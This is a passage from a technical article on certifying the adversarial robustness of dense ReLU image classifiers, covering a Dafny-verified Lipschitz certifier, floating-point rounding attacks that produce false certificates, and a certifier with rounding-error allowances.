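The test can also handle large sparse matrices, whose entries are mostly zero, such as the full matrix of a convolutional layer. Its speed then depends on whether $M^\top M$ is also sparse. For most of Rump's sparse examples, the proof took less than ten times as long as an ordinary estimate. But for one matrix with under 6% nonzero entries, $M^\top M$ had more than 91%, and the proof took 367 times as long.

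Gram iteration is the simpler choice for dense layers of moderate size without such structure. It needs no initial guess or retries, and running more steps tightens the bound.

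## A certifier whose code is proved correct

A certifier with sound upper bounds on the spectral norms can still have bugs elsewhere, such as the one in GloRo's comparison. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The verifier tries to prove that, for every possible input, the code satisfies conditions the programmer has written.

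### What a program verifier checks

The main conditions in Dafny are preconditions and postconditions. Code that calls a method must ensure that the method's precondition holds, and the method must then ensure that its postcondition holds when it returns. For example, the certifier's square-root method has the precondition x ≥ 0 and the postcondition that the result r is at least √x.

This method uses Heron's algorithm, a loop that repeatedly replaces r with the average of r and x/r. A verifier cannot check a loop for every possible number of passes, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before every pass. Here the invariant is r ≥ √x. Dafny proves that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it, so it also holds when the loop ends. The postcondition follows even if the loop stops after two million passes without reaching its tolerance.

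Some facts need a longer proof than Dafny's verifier can find by itself. The programmer can state such a fact as a lemma and write out the proof steps, which the verifier checks. Lemmas are not part of the program that runs.

*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2026) describes how Dafny checks a program. Dafny translates the annotated program into an intermediate language called Boogie, which generates logical formulas that must be true if the code meets its conditions. An automatic solver such as Z3 then tries to prove the formulas. If it fails, the code may be wrong, or the solver may have missed a proof.

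Dafny checks each method separately. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's conditions and ignores its code, as the official Dafny guide explains. Someone could therefore replace the certifier's Gram iteration with a faster algorithm and leave the rest of the proof unchanged, as long as the new algorithm satisfied the same postcondition.

### From a definition of robustness to a certificate

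The certifier represents a network N as a list of matrices. A function called ApplyNN defines the network's output: it multiplies the input by each matrix in turn and applies ReLU after every matrix except the last. For an input v with output v′ = ApplyNN(N, v), the prediction is robust at radius ε if

$$\forall u:\ \|v-u\| \le \varepsilon \implies \text{ArgMax}(v') = \text{ArgMax}(\text{ApplyNN}(N,u)),$$

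where ArgMax gives the position of the highest score, or the first such position in a tie. No program can test this condition directly, because there are infinitely many inputs u. The code has to compute something finite that implies it.

The method GenLipschitzBound computes the margin Lipschitz constant for two classes, i and k. It takes the network and a list of numbers, one per layer. Its precondition is that each number is at least the spectral norm of its layer. The method first subtracts row i of the output layer from row k and sets r to an upper bound on the length of the difference. It then works backwards through the other layers, multiplying r by each layer's number.

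The loop invariant is that r is a valid margin Lipschitz constant for the part of the network from the current layer to the output. Three lemmas support it:

- The spectral norm of a matrix with a single row is at most the length of that row.
- If a network has only an output layer, any upper bound on the norm of the difference between two rows is a valid margin Lipschitz constant for those two classes.
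- If r is valid for the later part of a network, and s is at least the norm of the layer in front of it, then s · r is valid for that layer and the later part together.

The first two lemmas establish the invariant before the loop starts, and the third shows that each pass preserves it. Once the loop has processed the first layer, the invariant covers the whole network and so implies the postcondition. For the small example network from the first section, r starts at about 1.41, which is valid for the output layer alone. One pass multiplies it by 2 and gives the constant 2.83.

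The last step is a method called Certify, which takes only the scores v′, the radius and the table of constants L. With x as the winning position, it goes through every other position i and returns "false" as soon as it finds

$$L_{ix}\,\varepsilon \ge v'_x - v'_i.$$

If it finds no such position, it returns "true". Its postcondition is that "true" implies the prediction is robust at radius ε, for every network N and input v such that ApplyNN(N, v) = v′ and L contains valid margin Lipschitz constants.

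The paper's text states this comparison backwards, requiring the margin to be less than the constant times the radius. The code is correct, and a program that followed the text would have failed verification because its postcondition would be false.

### Where GloRo's flaws would break the proof

GloRo is not written in Dafny, but a Dafny version with the same flaws would violate specific conditions.

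| Flaw in GloRo | Condition it violates | How it violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Added constant in the normalisation step | The computed norm is at least the true norm | The result can be too small |
| Masking of every class that ties with the winner | If Certify returns "true", the prediction is robust | The code never compares the tied classes |
| Underflow when squaring tiny weights | The computed length of a vector is at least its true length | The result can be zero for a nonzero vector |

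Power iteration would fail the condition in the first row even without the bug, because it approaches the norm from below. Gram iteration, which divides by a norm at each step, could have the same bug. Dafny requires a proof that no divisor is zero, and adding 10⁻⁹ to the divisor would satisfy this. But if the code later multiplied by the norm without the 10⁻⁹, the final bound could be too small, and the proof of the postcondition would fail.

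A counterexample for the second row is a version of the earlier tie example that has only an output layer, with weights 1 and −1. At the input 0, a version of Certify that skipped tied classes would return "true" at every radius. The verified code skips only the winner's position, so it compares the tied class and returns "false", even at radius 0, where every prediction is trivially robust. Returning "false" at radius 0 is stricter than soundness requires, but harmless.

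The third flaw depends on the type of number the program uses when it runs. Dafny's proofs are about real numbers, and its compiler turns the type `real` into exact fractions, so the square of a nonzero number is never zero. If someone rewrote the verified code to use float32, the proof would no longer apply and the underflow could return.

### What the proof takes for granted

Tobler and colleagues take three mathematical facts as axioms, which Dafny uses without proof. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the first lemma needs. Gram iteration relies on the other two, which are that $\|M^\top M\| = \|M\|^2$ and that the Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. The program also describes square roots and spectral norms only by their properties, and Dafny accepts without proof that numbers with these properties exist.

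All of this is standard mathematics, so the main risk is an incorrectly written axiom. Such an axiom could contradict the others, and a verifier can prove any statement from contradictory assumptions. The paper justifies how it handles truncation errors with another standard result, Weyl's inequality, but does not say whether the Dafny code proves it or assumes it.

The proof also relies on Dafny being correct. Nezamabadi and colleagues note that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that researchers have found soundness bugs in both. They built a formula generator and a compiler for part of the language and proved both correct in HOL4, a proof checker. Their version supports integers, Booleans, strings and arrays but not real numbers, so it cannot yet handle the certifier. A bug in Dafny would matter here only if it affected this program, so it is a smaller risk than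 bugs in unverified code.

A proof cannot show that the specification is the one a user needs. For example, the certifier measures distance at the input to the first matrix, so a user who standardises the pixels beforehand has to convert the radius.

The most important assumption is that the network computes with real numbers. The postcondition of Certify applies only if v′ is exactly ApplyNN(N, v), but the float32 scores of a deployed network usually differ slightly from that value. The definition of robustness also uses exact arithmetic for every nearby input. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and Murray later found false certificates caused by it.

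The certifier also handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. Biases would be easy to add, because subtracting one output from another cancels them, but the definition of ApplyNN would have to include them. Tobler and colleagues suggest that support for convolutional layers may be possible in future.

### Why verify the certifier and not the network

Most earlier methods for formally verifying robustness analyze the network symbolically. They track a whole region of inputs around one point through the layers and try to prove that the predicted class is the same throughout the region. The computation grows with the size of the network, and most of these methods have to repeat it for every input.

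Proving such a verifier's own code correct is even harder. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code (2025)* describes a mature neural network verifier as a complex library that would be nearly infeasible to verify directly.

A verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program checks, so that only the checker has to be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the built-in proof checker of Marabou, a well-known verifier, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may itself be unreliable. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) wrote a checker and proved it correct in Imandra, a system that can both run programs and prove theorems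 about them. The verifier must still find a proof for each property someone wants to check.

Likewise, the soundness of the Dafny certifier does not depend on GloRo's training code being correct, because the certifier computes its own Lipschitz constants from the finished weights. Bad training may reduce the number of certificates, but it cannot make them false.

Network size affects only the computation of the norms, which is done once. After that, certifying an output with n classes takes at most about 2n memory reads, 5n comparisons, n negations, n subtractions and n multiplications. Tobler and colleagues cite median times of 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds per output for other methods on comparable networks, compared with about 8 milliseconds for their own.

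Using a global constant can make the certifier less precise. On the CIFAR-10 model at radius 0.141, it certifies 46.12% of the test images, and Murray's attacks changed the prediction for 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided. Stronger attacks might change the prediction for some of these, but Murray takes the size of the group as a sign that the global bound is loose.

However, symbolic reasoning is not always more precise. Murray compared the Lipschitz certifier with DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds for each neuron around a given input. Both methods assumed real arithmetic, and their VRA on the same models was as follows.

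| Model | Lipschitz certifier | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 97.09% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 49.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 41.26% |

DeepPoly had the easier task because it had to cover only a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. But GloRo's training method optimised these networks for Lipschitz certification, which favours the first column. The results therefore do not show which method would be more precise on networks trained another way.

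### Certified accuracy on trained models

Tobler and colleagues trained three classifiers with GloRo's method, then removed the extra ⊥ score, which left ordinary dense ReLU networks. They compared the VRA computed by the verified certifier with the VRA computed by GloRo's own code.

| Model | Hidden layers | Radius | Accuracy | Verified VRA | GloRo's VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 of 128 neurons | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% |
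| Fashion MNIST | 1 of 256, 11 of 128 | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 512, 1 of 256, 6 of 128 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% |

The differences are 1, 3 and 22 images out of 10,000, so users would lose very little by switching to verified code for these models.

On MNIST, the certificates also come close to the best possible result. Tobler and colleagues ran three kinds of gradient-based attack on the model, and its predictions for about 97.46% of the test images did not change under any of them. The certified rate is 1.72 percentage points lower, at 95.74%, and includes wrongly classified images. If the network runs in real arithmetic, the true share of robust predictions must lie between these two figures.

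The restriction to dense ReLU networks has a much larger effect on CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified VRA of 78.1% for a more advanced design at the same radius, about 42 points above their own result. A better certifier could not raise their model's VRA to 78.1%, because VRA cannot exceed accuracy and the model classifies only 57.7% of the images correctly.

The close agreement with GloRo shows that GloRo's unverified norm estimates were nearly right for these three models, but it does not rule out errors on crafted models, such as the rescaled MNIST classifier. The verified certifier's proof covers crafted weights as well as trained ones.

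### Later work in Rocq and Lean

Murray's certifier is the direct successor to the Dafny program. Its theory also covers floating-point execution, and its Rocq proof again takes standard properties of the spectral norm as axioms. In a test on the three image models, the real-arithmetic part of the unverified Python program exactly reproduced the Dafny certifier's outputs, which is good evidence but not a proof. Murray leaves generating a running certifier from the Rocq proof to future work.

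*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks in Lean, another proof checker, so that the same definition can be run and used in proofs. This reduces the risk that a proof describes a different network from the one in use. TorchLean can check certificates from outside programs against its own definition of the network, so those programs don't have to be trusted. The certificates are intervals or linear bounds on the network's values, as in DeepPoly, rather than Lipschitz constants. The proof doesn't cover TorchLean's fast GPU code.

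*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers (2025)* presents ProveSound, a tool that automates soundness proofs for certifiers based on such bounds. The proofs cover specifications of the certifiers' mathematical rules, so a separate implementation could still contain bugs like GloRo's.

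## False certificates caused by rounding

The proof behind the Dafny certifier applies to real arithmetic, but deployed networks compute in floating point. Rounding in either the certifier or the network can make a certificate false. The certifier may round a Lipschitz constant down or a radius up. If the certifier uses exact fractions, that removes its own rounding error but not the network's.

### How floating-point numbers round

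A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits (the significand) and a power of two that sets its scale. Float32 keeps 24 significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 10⁻⁷ just above 1 to 1/16 near a million. After each operation, the machine normally rounds the result to the nearest number in the format. The largest relative error this can cause is the unit roundoff, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for float32.

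The relative error can be much larger for results very close to zero, because they underflow, losing digits or becoming zero, as in GloRo's third flaw.

For numbers of ordinary size, rounding does the most damage when large numbers cancel. In float32, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1, so the order of operations can change the result. The rounding error is tiny compared with 100,000,000 but as large as the correct answer.

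### Certifiers that round the radius up

A linear classifier with two classes is the simplest case of a Lipschitz certificate. It computes w · x + b and predicts a class from the sign. The Lipschitz constant of this score is exactly ‖w‖, so the certified radius

$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

is the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. The formula has no slack, so if a program rounds R up even in the last digit, the certificate is false.

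*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) introduced an attack called rounding search to exploit such errors. Ordinary attacks are too coarse to do so, because the computed radius may exceed the true one only in the 13th decimal place. Rounding search moves from x straight towards the boundary by the full computed radius, then tries thousands of nearby points, changing each coordinate of the perturbation by at most two floating-point steps. The attack succeeds if one of these points is classified differently from x and still lies within the computed radius. For one image of a handwritten digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and the search found a differently classified image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924.

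Computing that distance also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues use two threat models. The weak model requires the distance computed in floating point to be within the certified radius. The strong model requires an upper bound on the true distance to be within that radius. A successful attack in the weak model may therefore use a point slightly outside the certified ball, whereas a successful attack in the strong model refutes the certificate.

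For ReLU networks, the attack relies on the network being linear in a small region around almost every input. It takes small steps in the direction that raises the target class's score fastest relative to the current class's score, and recalculates this direction as it goes. Two of the verifiers tested, β-CROWN and one based on a mixed-integer solver, only check whether a given radius is safe. For these, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius equal to the example's distance from the original input.

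| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| 45 linear classifiers of MNIST digit pairs | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, network with one hidden neuron | 2.6% | not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden neurons, positive hidden weights | 60.76% | not tested |
| Mixed-integer solver, 100 hidden neurons, ordinary weights | 15.83% | not tested |
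| Randomized smoothing | up to 21.11% | not tested |

The attack's success rate on random linear classifiers levels off near 50% because the attack works only when the computed radius is too large, and rounding is about as likely to lower the radius as to raise it. In the strong model, the search succeeded at least once on only 11 of the 45 digit classifiers, but an exact certificate should allow no successes.

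The results for neural networks are harder to interpret. The attack computes the network's prediction in floating point, so a success may come from rounding in the verifier, the network or the measured distance. A mixed-integer solver also accepts small violations of its constraints, which may partly explain the attack's high success rates against it.

The result for randomized smoothing is even weaker evidence. A smoothed classifier's prediction is random, and the attack tried 1,000 points per image, so some class changes may be sampling noise. The 21.11% rate came from using only 100 noisy copies per estimate, and it fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies at the same noise level.

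### Interval arithmetic as a defence

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed constant from every radius is not safe, whatever the constant. Their example is a linear classifier whose computed radius is wrong by as much as 1,000. The example is extreme, since the radius is above 10¹⁶ and the relative error is tiny. But reducing every radius by a fixed percentage would not be safe either. If w · x and b are large and nearly cancel, the rounding error depends on their size and can be large relative to the radius, which depends on their small difference.

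One proposed fix is rounded interval arithmetic, in which the program stores a lower and an upper bound for every number and, after each operation, rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The fraction 1/3, for example, becomes the two floating-point numbers on either side of it. If the program evaluates the whole radius formula this way, the exact radius must lie between the final bounds, so the certifier can safely report the lower one. With this change, rounding search failed on every random linear classifier in both threat models.

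A Lipschitz certifier could use intervals in the same way, by comparing a lower bound on the margin with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant times the radius. Tobler and colleagues suggest that interval arithmetic might speed up their exact-fraction certifier. However, intervals protect only against rounding, so they would not turn a power-iteration estimate into an upper bound.

The defence also does not account for rounding in the network. Jin and colleagues assume that the classifier's output at x is exact and prove that the reported radius is safe for a classifier that computes with real numbers. The deployed network could still round differently at another input in the ball and predict another class.

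### Earlier attacks through the network's rounding

Most earlier work on rounding in the network's computation studied other kinds of verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a complete verifier and found an input that refuted its claim of robustness in 82 of 320 tests. The tests covered five ways of running the same networks on CPUs and GPUs, and some of the verifier's claims were false under each one.

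Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounding a network's exact output from bounding every output a deployed copy can produce. The two differ because deployed copies may use a different number format or add numbers in a different order, and parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed some behaviour that depended on the format and some that depended on the order of summation. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the deployed one.

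Rounding can also cause false certificates in randomized smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) construct a classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although an adversarial example lies 0.8 away. They also give a sound procedure that takes almost no extra time on images.

Researchers had reasons to expect rounding to cause fewer false certificates with Lipschitz-based methods. Voráček and Hein estimated rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ per layer and argued that a network with a small Lipschitz constant would not magnify them much. Jia and Rinard's results suggested that an incomplete verifier's conservative bounds also help. Their attack needs inputs that only just pass the robustness check. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified none of these inputs, although it had certified 29 of the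 32 original images. But they could still get false certificates from CROWN when they chose the network themselves.

### When slack is enough to absorb rounding

Murray asked whether the slack in a Lipschitz certificate is enough to absorb the network's rounding. The slack can be written down exactly. Let m be the margin in exact arithmetic and m̂ the margin computed by the deployed network. The certifier accepts x if m̂(x) is greater than Lε, where L is the margin Lipschitz constant. The certificate is false if some x′ within ε of x has m̂(x′) below zero. Combining the two conditions gives

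$$[\hat m(x) - m(x)] + [m(x') - \hat m(x')] \;>\; [\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon] + [L\varepsilon - (m(x) - m(x'))].$$

The left side is the combined effect of rounding at the two inputs. On the right, the first bracket is the amount by which x passed the check, and the second is the amount by which Lε exceeds the actual decrease in the margin. A certificate can be false only if the combined rounding effect exceeds the sum of these two amounts.

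At a very small radius, rounding errors can easily exceed the second bracket, because the bracket is at most 2Lε and shrinks with the radius, while the errors stay about the same size. An input close enough to the decision boundary can therefore pass the check by a tiny amount and still have a false certificate.

Murray searched for falsely certified inputs on Tobler and colleagues' three image classifiers, using the constants from their verified certifier. The search starts from a test image and uses the existing DeepFool attack to cross the decision boundary. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the crossing point and the original image until it finds a certified point with a differently classified point inside its certified radius. Finally, it moves the certified point outwards to make the radius as large as it can. The search found false certificates for all three models. Murray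 stopped after 30 for each model, all of which were confirmed with exact arithmetic.

| Format used to run the network | Unit roundoff | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

In every format, the radii range from slightly below the unit roundoff to a few dozen times that value. At float32 they are far too small to matter for ordinary images. Changing one pixel by a single step on the 8-bit scale moves the input by 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 2,000 times the largest radius. At float16 the largest radius is 0.009, so false certificates can involve changes larger than one pixel step.

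A second search tested the certificates people would use in practice. For each certified test image, it looked for another 8-bit image that lies within the model's standard radius but that the float32 network classifies differently. Each attack took 200 gradient steps from each of five starting points, rounding every intermediate result to valid pixel values.

This search found no false certificate on any of the three models. It could have missed some, but the inequality makes them unlikely, since the rounding errors are very small and most test images pass the check by a wide margin. Murray concludes that for these models, images and radii, a certifier based on real arithmetic is sound in practice. This conclusion depends on the rounding errors being small, which the certifier does not check.

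### A large bias that cancels only in exact arithmetic

Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and set the biases of the output layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel, except that the neurons in that layer are always active, so their ReLU has no effect. In float32, the rounding errors made while the numbers are large remain after the subtraction.

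The small example network shows how this produces a false certificate. Let its first score be the first hidden value, 2x₁, and fix its second score at 1.1. At (1, 0.2) the scores are 2 and 1.1, so the margin is 0.9. The margin has Lipschitz constant 2, so the certified radius is 0.9/2 = 0.45. This radius is correct in exact arithmetic, because the first class wins whenever x₁ is above 0.55.

We now add 4,000,000 to the first hidden value and subtract the same amount from the first score. Neighbouring float32 numbers near four million are 0.25 apart, so the hidden value is effectively rounded to a multiple of 0.25.

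| Input | First score, exact | First score, float32 with the bias | Second score | Class in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | first |
| (0.555, 0.2) | 1.11 | 1 | 1.1 | second |

The two inputs are 0.445 apart, so the certificate for radius 0.45 is false. The certifier cannot detect the error because the scores at (1, 0.2) and the Lipschitz constant are both unchanged. The constant does not depend on the biases, since they cancel when we compare two inputs.

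In Murray's MNIST model, the last hidden layer outputs values close to a million, where the gaps between float32 numbers are about half a million times wider than they are just above 1. The output layer multiplies these values by its weights and adds up 128 products, making rounding errors in proportion to their size. Subtracting the compensating bias then returns the score to an ordinary size but leaves the accumulated errors in it. The difference between the deployed network's scores and the exact ones grew by about six orders of magnitude.

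The model still looks normal in tests. Its accuracy is 98.33%, down from 98.40% before the change, and the certifier accepts 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The search over 8-bit images refuted 24 of these certificates. The same change had a larger effect on the other two models, and each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Added bias | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of all certificates |
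|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, since the search can miss counterexamples. Every refuted certificate was for an unmodified test image at a standard radius, and the counterexample was also a valid 8-bit image, so restricting a certifier to valid 8-bit images would not stop the attack.

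Tobler and colleagues' proof covers only networks without biases, so these models fall outside it. But Lipschitz constants do not depend on biases, so extending the certifier to support them would not change the constants or the comparison, and it would issue the same false certificates. A person who inspected the model would easily notice a bias of a million, but a Lipschitz certifier does not check for one.

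The biased models also show that a small Lipschitz constant is not enough to keep rounding errors under control. The constant limits how much later layers magnify an existing error, but each layer also adds new errors that depend on the size of the numbers being rounded.

### Why a larger Lipschitz constant does not help

A certifier cannot practically allow for rounding by using the Lipschitz constant of the floating-point network itself, because rounding turns a smooth slope into steps and can make that constant very large. In the biased example network, the first score is 1 at x₁ = 0.5625 and 1.25 at the next float32 number, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ larger. The score therefore changes about 4.2 million times as much as the input, although the exact network has a Lipschitz constant of 2. With a constant of 4.2 million, the certified radius at (1, 0.2) would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

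Ordinary networks also have such steps, but smaller ones. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth and found that the network's scores fluctuated irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off.

A network computed in float32 has a finite Lipschitz constant because it has finitely many possible inputs, but that constant is too large to give a useful radius. Moderately increasing the exact network's constant is not safe either, because the allowance this adds is proportional to the radius and vanishes as the radius shrinks, while the rounding errors do not. A certifier therefore has to keep the exact network's constant and subtract a separate allowance for rounding from the margin. This allowance must cover rounding errors at every input in the ball, not just at x, because the certificate depends on all of them.

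## Certificates that account for the network's rounding

Murray's certifier subtracts the usual Lε from the margin, along with two allowances for rounding. The first covers rounding in the scores that the network computes at the input x. The second covers rounding in the scores it could compute at any input within ε of x that the number format can represent, since the deployed network can receive no other inputs from that ball. The certifier calculates both allowances by bounding, from the first layer to the last, how far the deployed network's values can be from the exact ones.

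### Rounding error in one layer

Each neuron in a dense layer multiplies its n inputs by n weights, adds up the products and then adds a bias. The machine rounds after every operation. Before the bias, each product goes through at most n roundings, one when the machine forms it and up to n − 1 as the machine adds the others. Each rounding causes a relative error of at most u, the unit roundoff, so the total relative error is at most

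$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1.$$

The float64 Gram iteration uses the same factor, but here u is the unit roundoff of the format in which the network runs. For float32 and 784 inputs, $\gamma_n$ is about 0.00005.

For a layer with weight matrix W and input z, the machine therefore computes

$$\mathrm{fl}(Wz) = (W + \Delta W)\,z + \eta, \qquad |\Delta W| \le \gamma_n |W|,$$

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values and the inequality holds for each entry. The vector η covers underflow and is negligible at float32, where each product contributes less than 10⁻⁴⁵. The bound holds for any order of summation.

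The error $\Delta W z$ has length at most $\gamma_n \,\||W|\|\,\|z\|$. The norm of |W| is often several times larger than the norm of W, but the bound must use |W| because rounding errors remain even when products with opposite signs cancel. Adding the bias b requires one more rounding, which raises the factor to $\gamma_{n+1}$ and adds an error of at most u‖b‖.

### How large the values can become

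Rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded, so the certifier needs an upper bound on the length of each layer's output. Murray calls these bounds radii. For a ReLU network they are

$$r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon, \qquad r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\, r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|.$$

Unlike the Lipschitz constant, the radii depend on the biases, so a bias of a million makes them large.

The error model also requires that no result overflows. It isn't enough to check the final value of a dot product, because a partial sum can overflow even if later terms would have cancelled it. The certifier therefore bounds the sum of the products' absolute values. With $D_{\ell-1}$ for the largest possible rounding error in the layer's input, that sum is at most

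$$S_\ell = \max_i \|w_{\ell,i}\| \,(r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}),$$

where $w_{\ell,i}$ is row i of the weight matrix. The check passes if $S_\ell(1+\gamma_n)$, plus the largest bias and a minute underflow term, is below the largest number in the format. A similar check covers the largest single product.

Each layer's overflow check uses the rounding error from the previous layer, and the layer's own rounding error bound is valid only after that check has passed. The certifier avoids circularity by alternating between the two, starting from the input, which has no rounding error. Murray's models all passed the overflow checks comfortably at float32.

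### How the error grows from layer to layer

The bound on the rounding error starts at $D_0 = 0$ and follows the recursion

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell,$$

$$\alpha_\ell = \|W_\ell\| + \gamma_{n+1}\||W_\ell|\|, \qquad \beta_\ell = \gamma_{n+1}\||W_\ell|\|\,r_{\ell-1} + u\|b_\ell\|.$$

Here n is the number of inputs to layer ℓ, and β also includes the negligible underflow term. ReLU adds nothing because it does not round and never increases distances.

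| Part of the new bound | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $\|W_\ell\| D_{\ell-1}$ | The layer stretches the error that it receives |
| $\gamma_{n+1}\||W_\ell|\| D_{\ell-1}$ | The layer makes rounding errors on the erroneous part of its input |
| $\gamma_{n+1}\||W_\ell|\| r_{\ell-1}$ | The layer makes rounding errors on the exact part of its input |
| $u\|b_\ell\|$ | The bias takes part in one rounded addition |

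At the output, only the margin between the winner j and a competitor i matters. Let $w_j$ and $w_i$ be their rows in the last weight matrix, and let D and r be the bounds for the last hidden layer. The computed margin then differs from the exact one by at most

$$E = \left(\|w_j - w_i\| + \gamma_{n+1}\,\||w_j|+|w_i|\|\right) D + \gamma_{n+1}\,\||w_j|+|w_i|\|\, r + u\,(|b_j|+|b_i|),$$

again plus a negligible underflow term. The rounding terms contain the sum of the rows' absolute values because the machine computes the two scores separately, so their rounding errors need not cancel.

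### The test and its proof

The certifier computes E twice. Starting from $r_0 = \|x\|$ gives $E_x$, the allowance at x alone. Starting from $r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon$ gives $E_{\text{ball}}$, which is valid throughout the ball. With $\hat m$ for the margin computed by the deployed network, the certifier accepts x if every competitor passes the test

$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_x - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

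To prove that this is sound, take any representable input x′ within ε of x, and let m be the exact margin. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat m(x') &\ge m(x') - E_{\text{ball}} && \text{(rounding at } x')\\
&\ge m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} && \text{(Lipschitz constant of the exact network)}\\
&\ge \hat m(x) - E_x - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} && \text{(rounding at } x).
\end{aligned}
$$

If the last line is positive for every competitor, class j also has the highest computed score at x′. The Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network, so it bounds the difference between the exact margins at x and x′. The proof therefore has to account for rounding twice, once at each point, to relate the exact margins to the computed ones.

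The error bounds hold for any order of summation, so the certifier and the network can run on machines that add in different orders. Szász and colleagues built backdoors that exploit such differences, but this certificate would still be sound against them if both machines round each operation in the standard way.

### The small network with numbers

The biased example from the previous section, whose first layer is diag(2, 1), shows what the new test changes. At (1, 0.2) the margin is 0.9 and the Lipschitz constant is 2. For a radius of 0.448, the real-arithmetic test certifies the input because the margin exceeds 2 × 0.448 = 0.896 by 0.004.

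Without the large bias, the input has length 1.020, so $r_0$ for the ball is 1.468. Each layer has two inputs, and $\gamma_3$ at float32 is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The first layer's error is then at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ × 2 × 1.468, or about 5.2 × 10⁻⁷. With the bias of 4,000,000, the term u‖b‖ alone contributes 0.238.

| Quantity | Without the large bias | With the large bias |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound after the first layer, over the ball | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.238 |
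| $E_x$ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.192 |
| $E_{\text{ball}}$ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.192 |
| Margin minus Lε | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Result of the full test | 0.003998 | −2.38 |

The certifier accepts the ordinary network and correctly rejects the biased one, which has a counterexample at distance 0.445. Rounding changed the margin by only 0.11 at that counterexample, so the total allowance of 2.38 is very conservative. With that allowance, the certifier would reject the input even at radius zero.

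Murray's certifier likewise rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, and it certified nothing on the three biased image models at their standard radii.

### Measuring the error before deployment

The bounds on ordinary models are also loose, because they assume the worst case in every layer. Before deployment, a developer can reduce them by running the same network in float64 as well. Float64 represents every float32 weight exactly, and its rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller.

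Murray's Hybrid-Centre mode uses this run to measure the rounding error at x. If $\hat z$ and $\hat z^{64}$ are the last hidden layer's outputs in float32 and float64, the triangle inequality bounds the float32 error by

$$\|\hat z - \hat z^{64}\| + D^{64},$$

where $D^{64}$ is the worst-case bound for float64. This replaces D in the formula for $E_x$. A measurement at x cannot directly give the error elsewhere in the ball, so $E_{\text{ball}}$ stays the same.

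The Measured-Radii mode also tightens $E_{\text{ball}}$ by using better bounds on the size of the values. The standard radii assume that every layer stretches its input by its full norm, which rarely happens, and the resulting overestimates multiply across the layers of a deep network. The measured radius for a layer is the length of its float64 output at x, plus ε times the product of the norms up to that layer, plus the float64 error bound. For the input (0.2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the standard radius after the layer diag(2, 1) is 2.24. The hidden vector is (0.4, 1), so the measured radius is 1.28.

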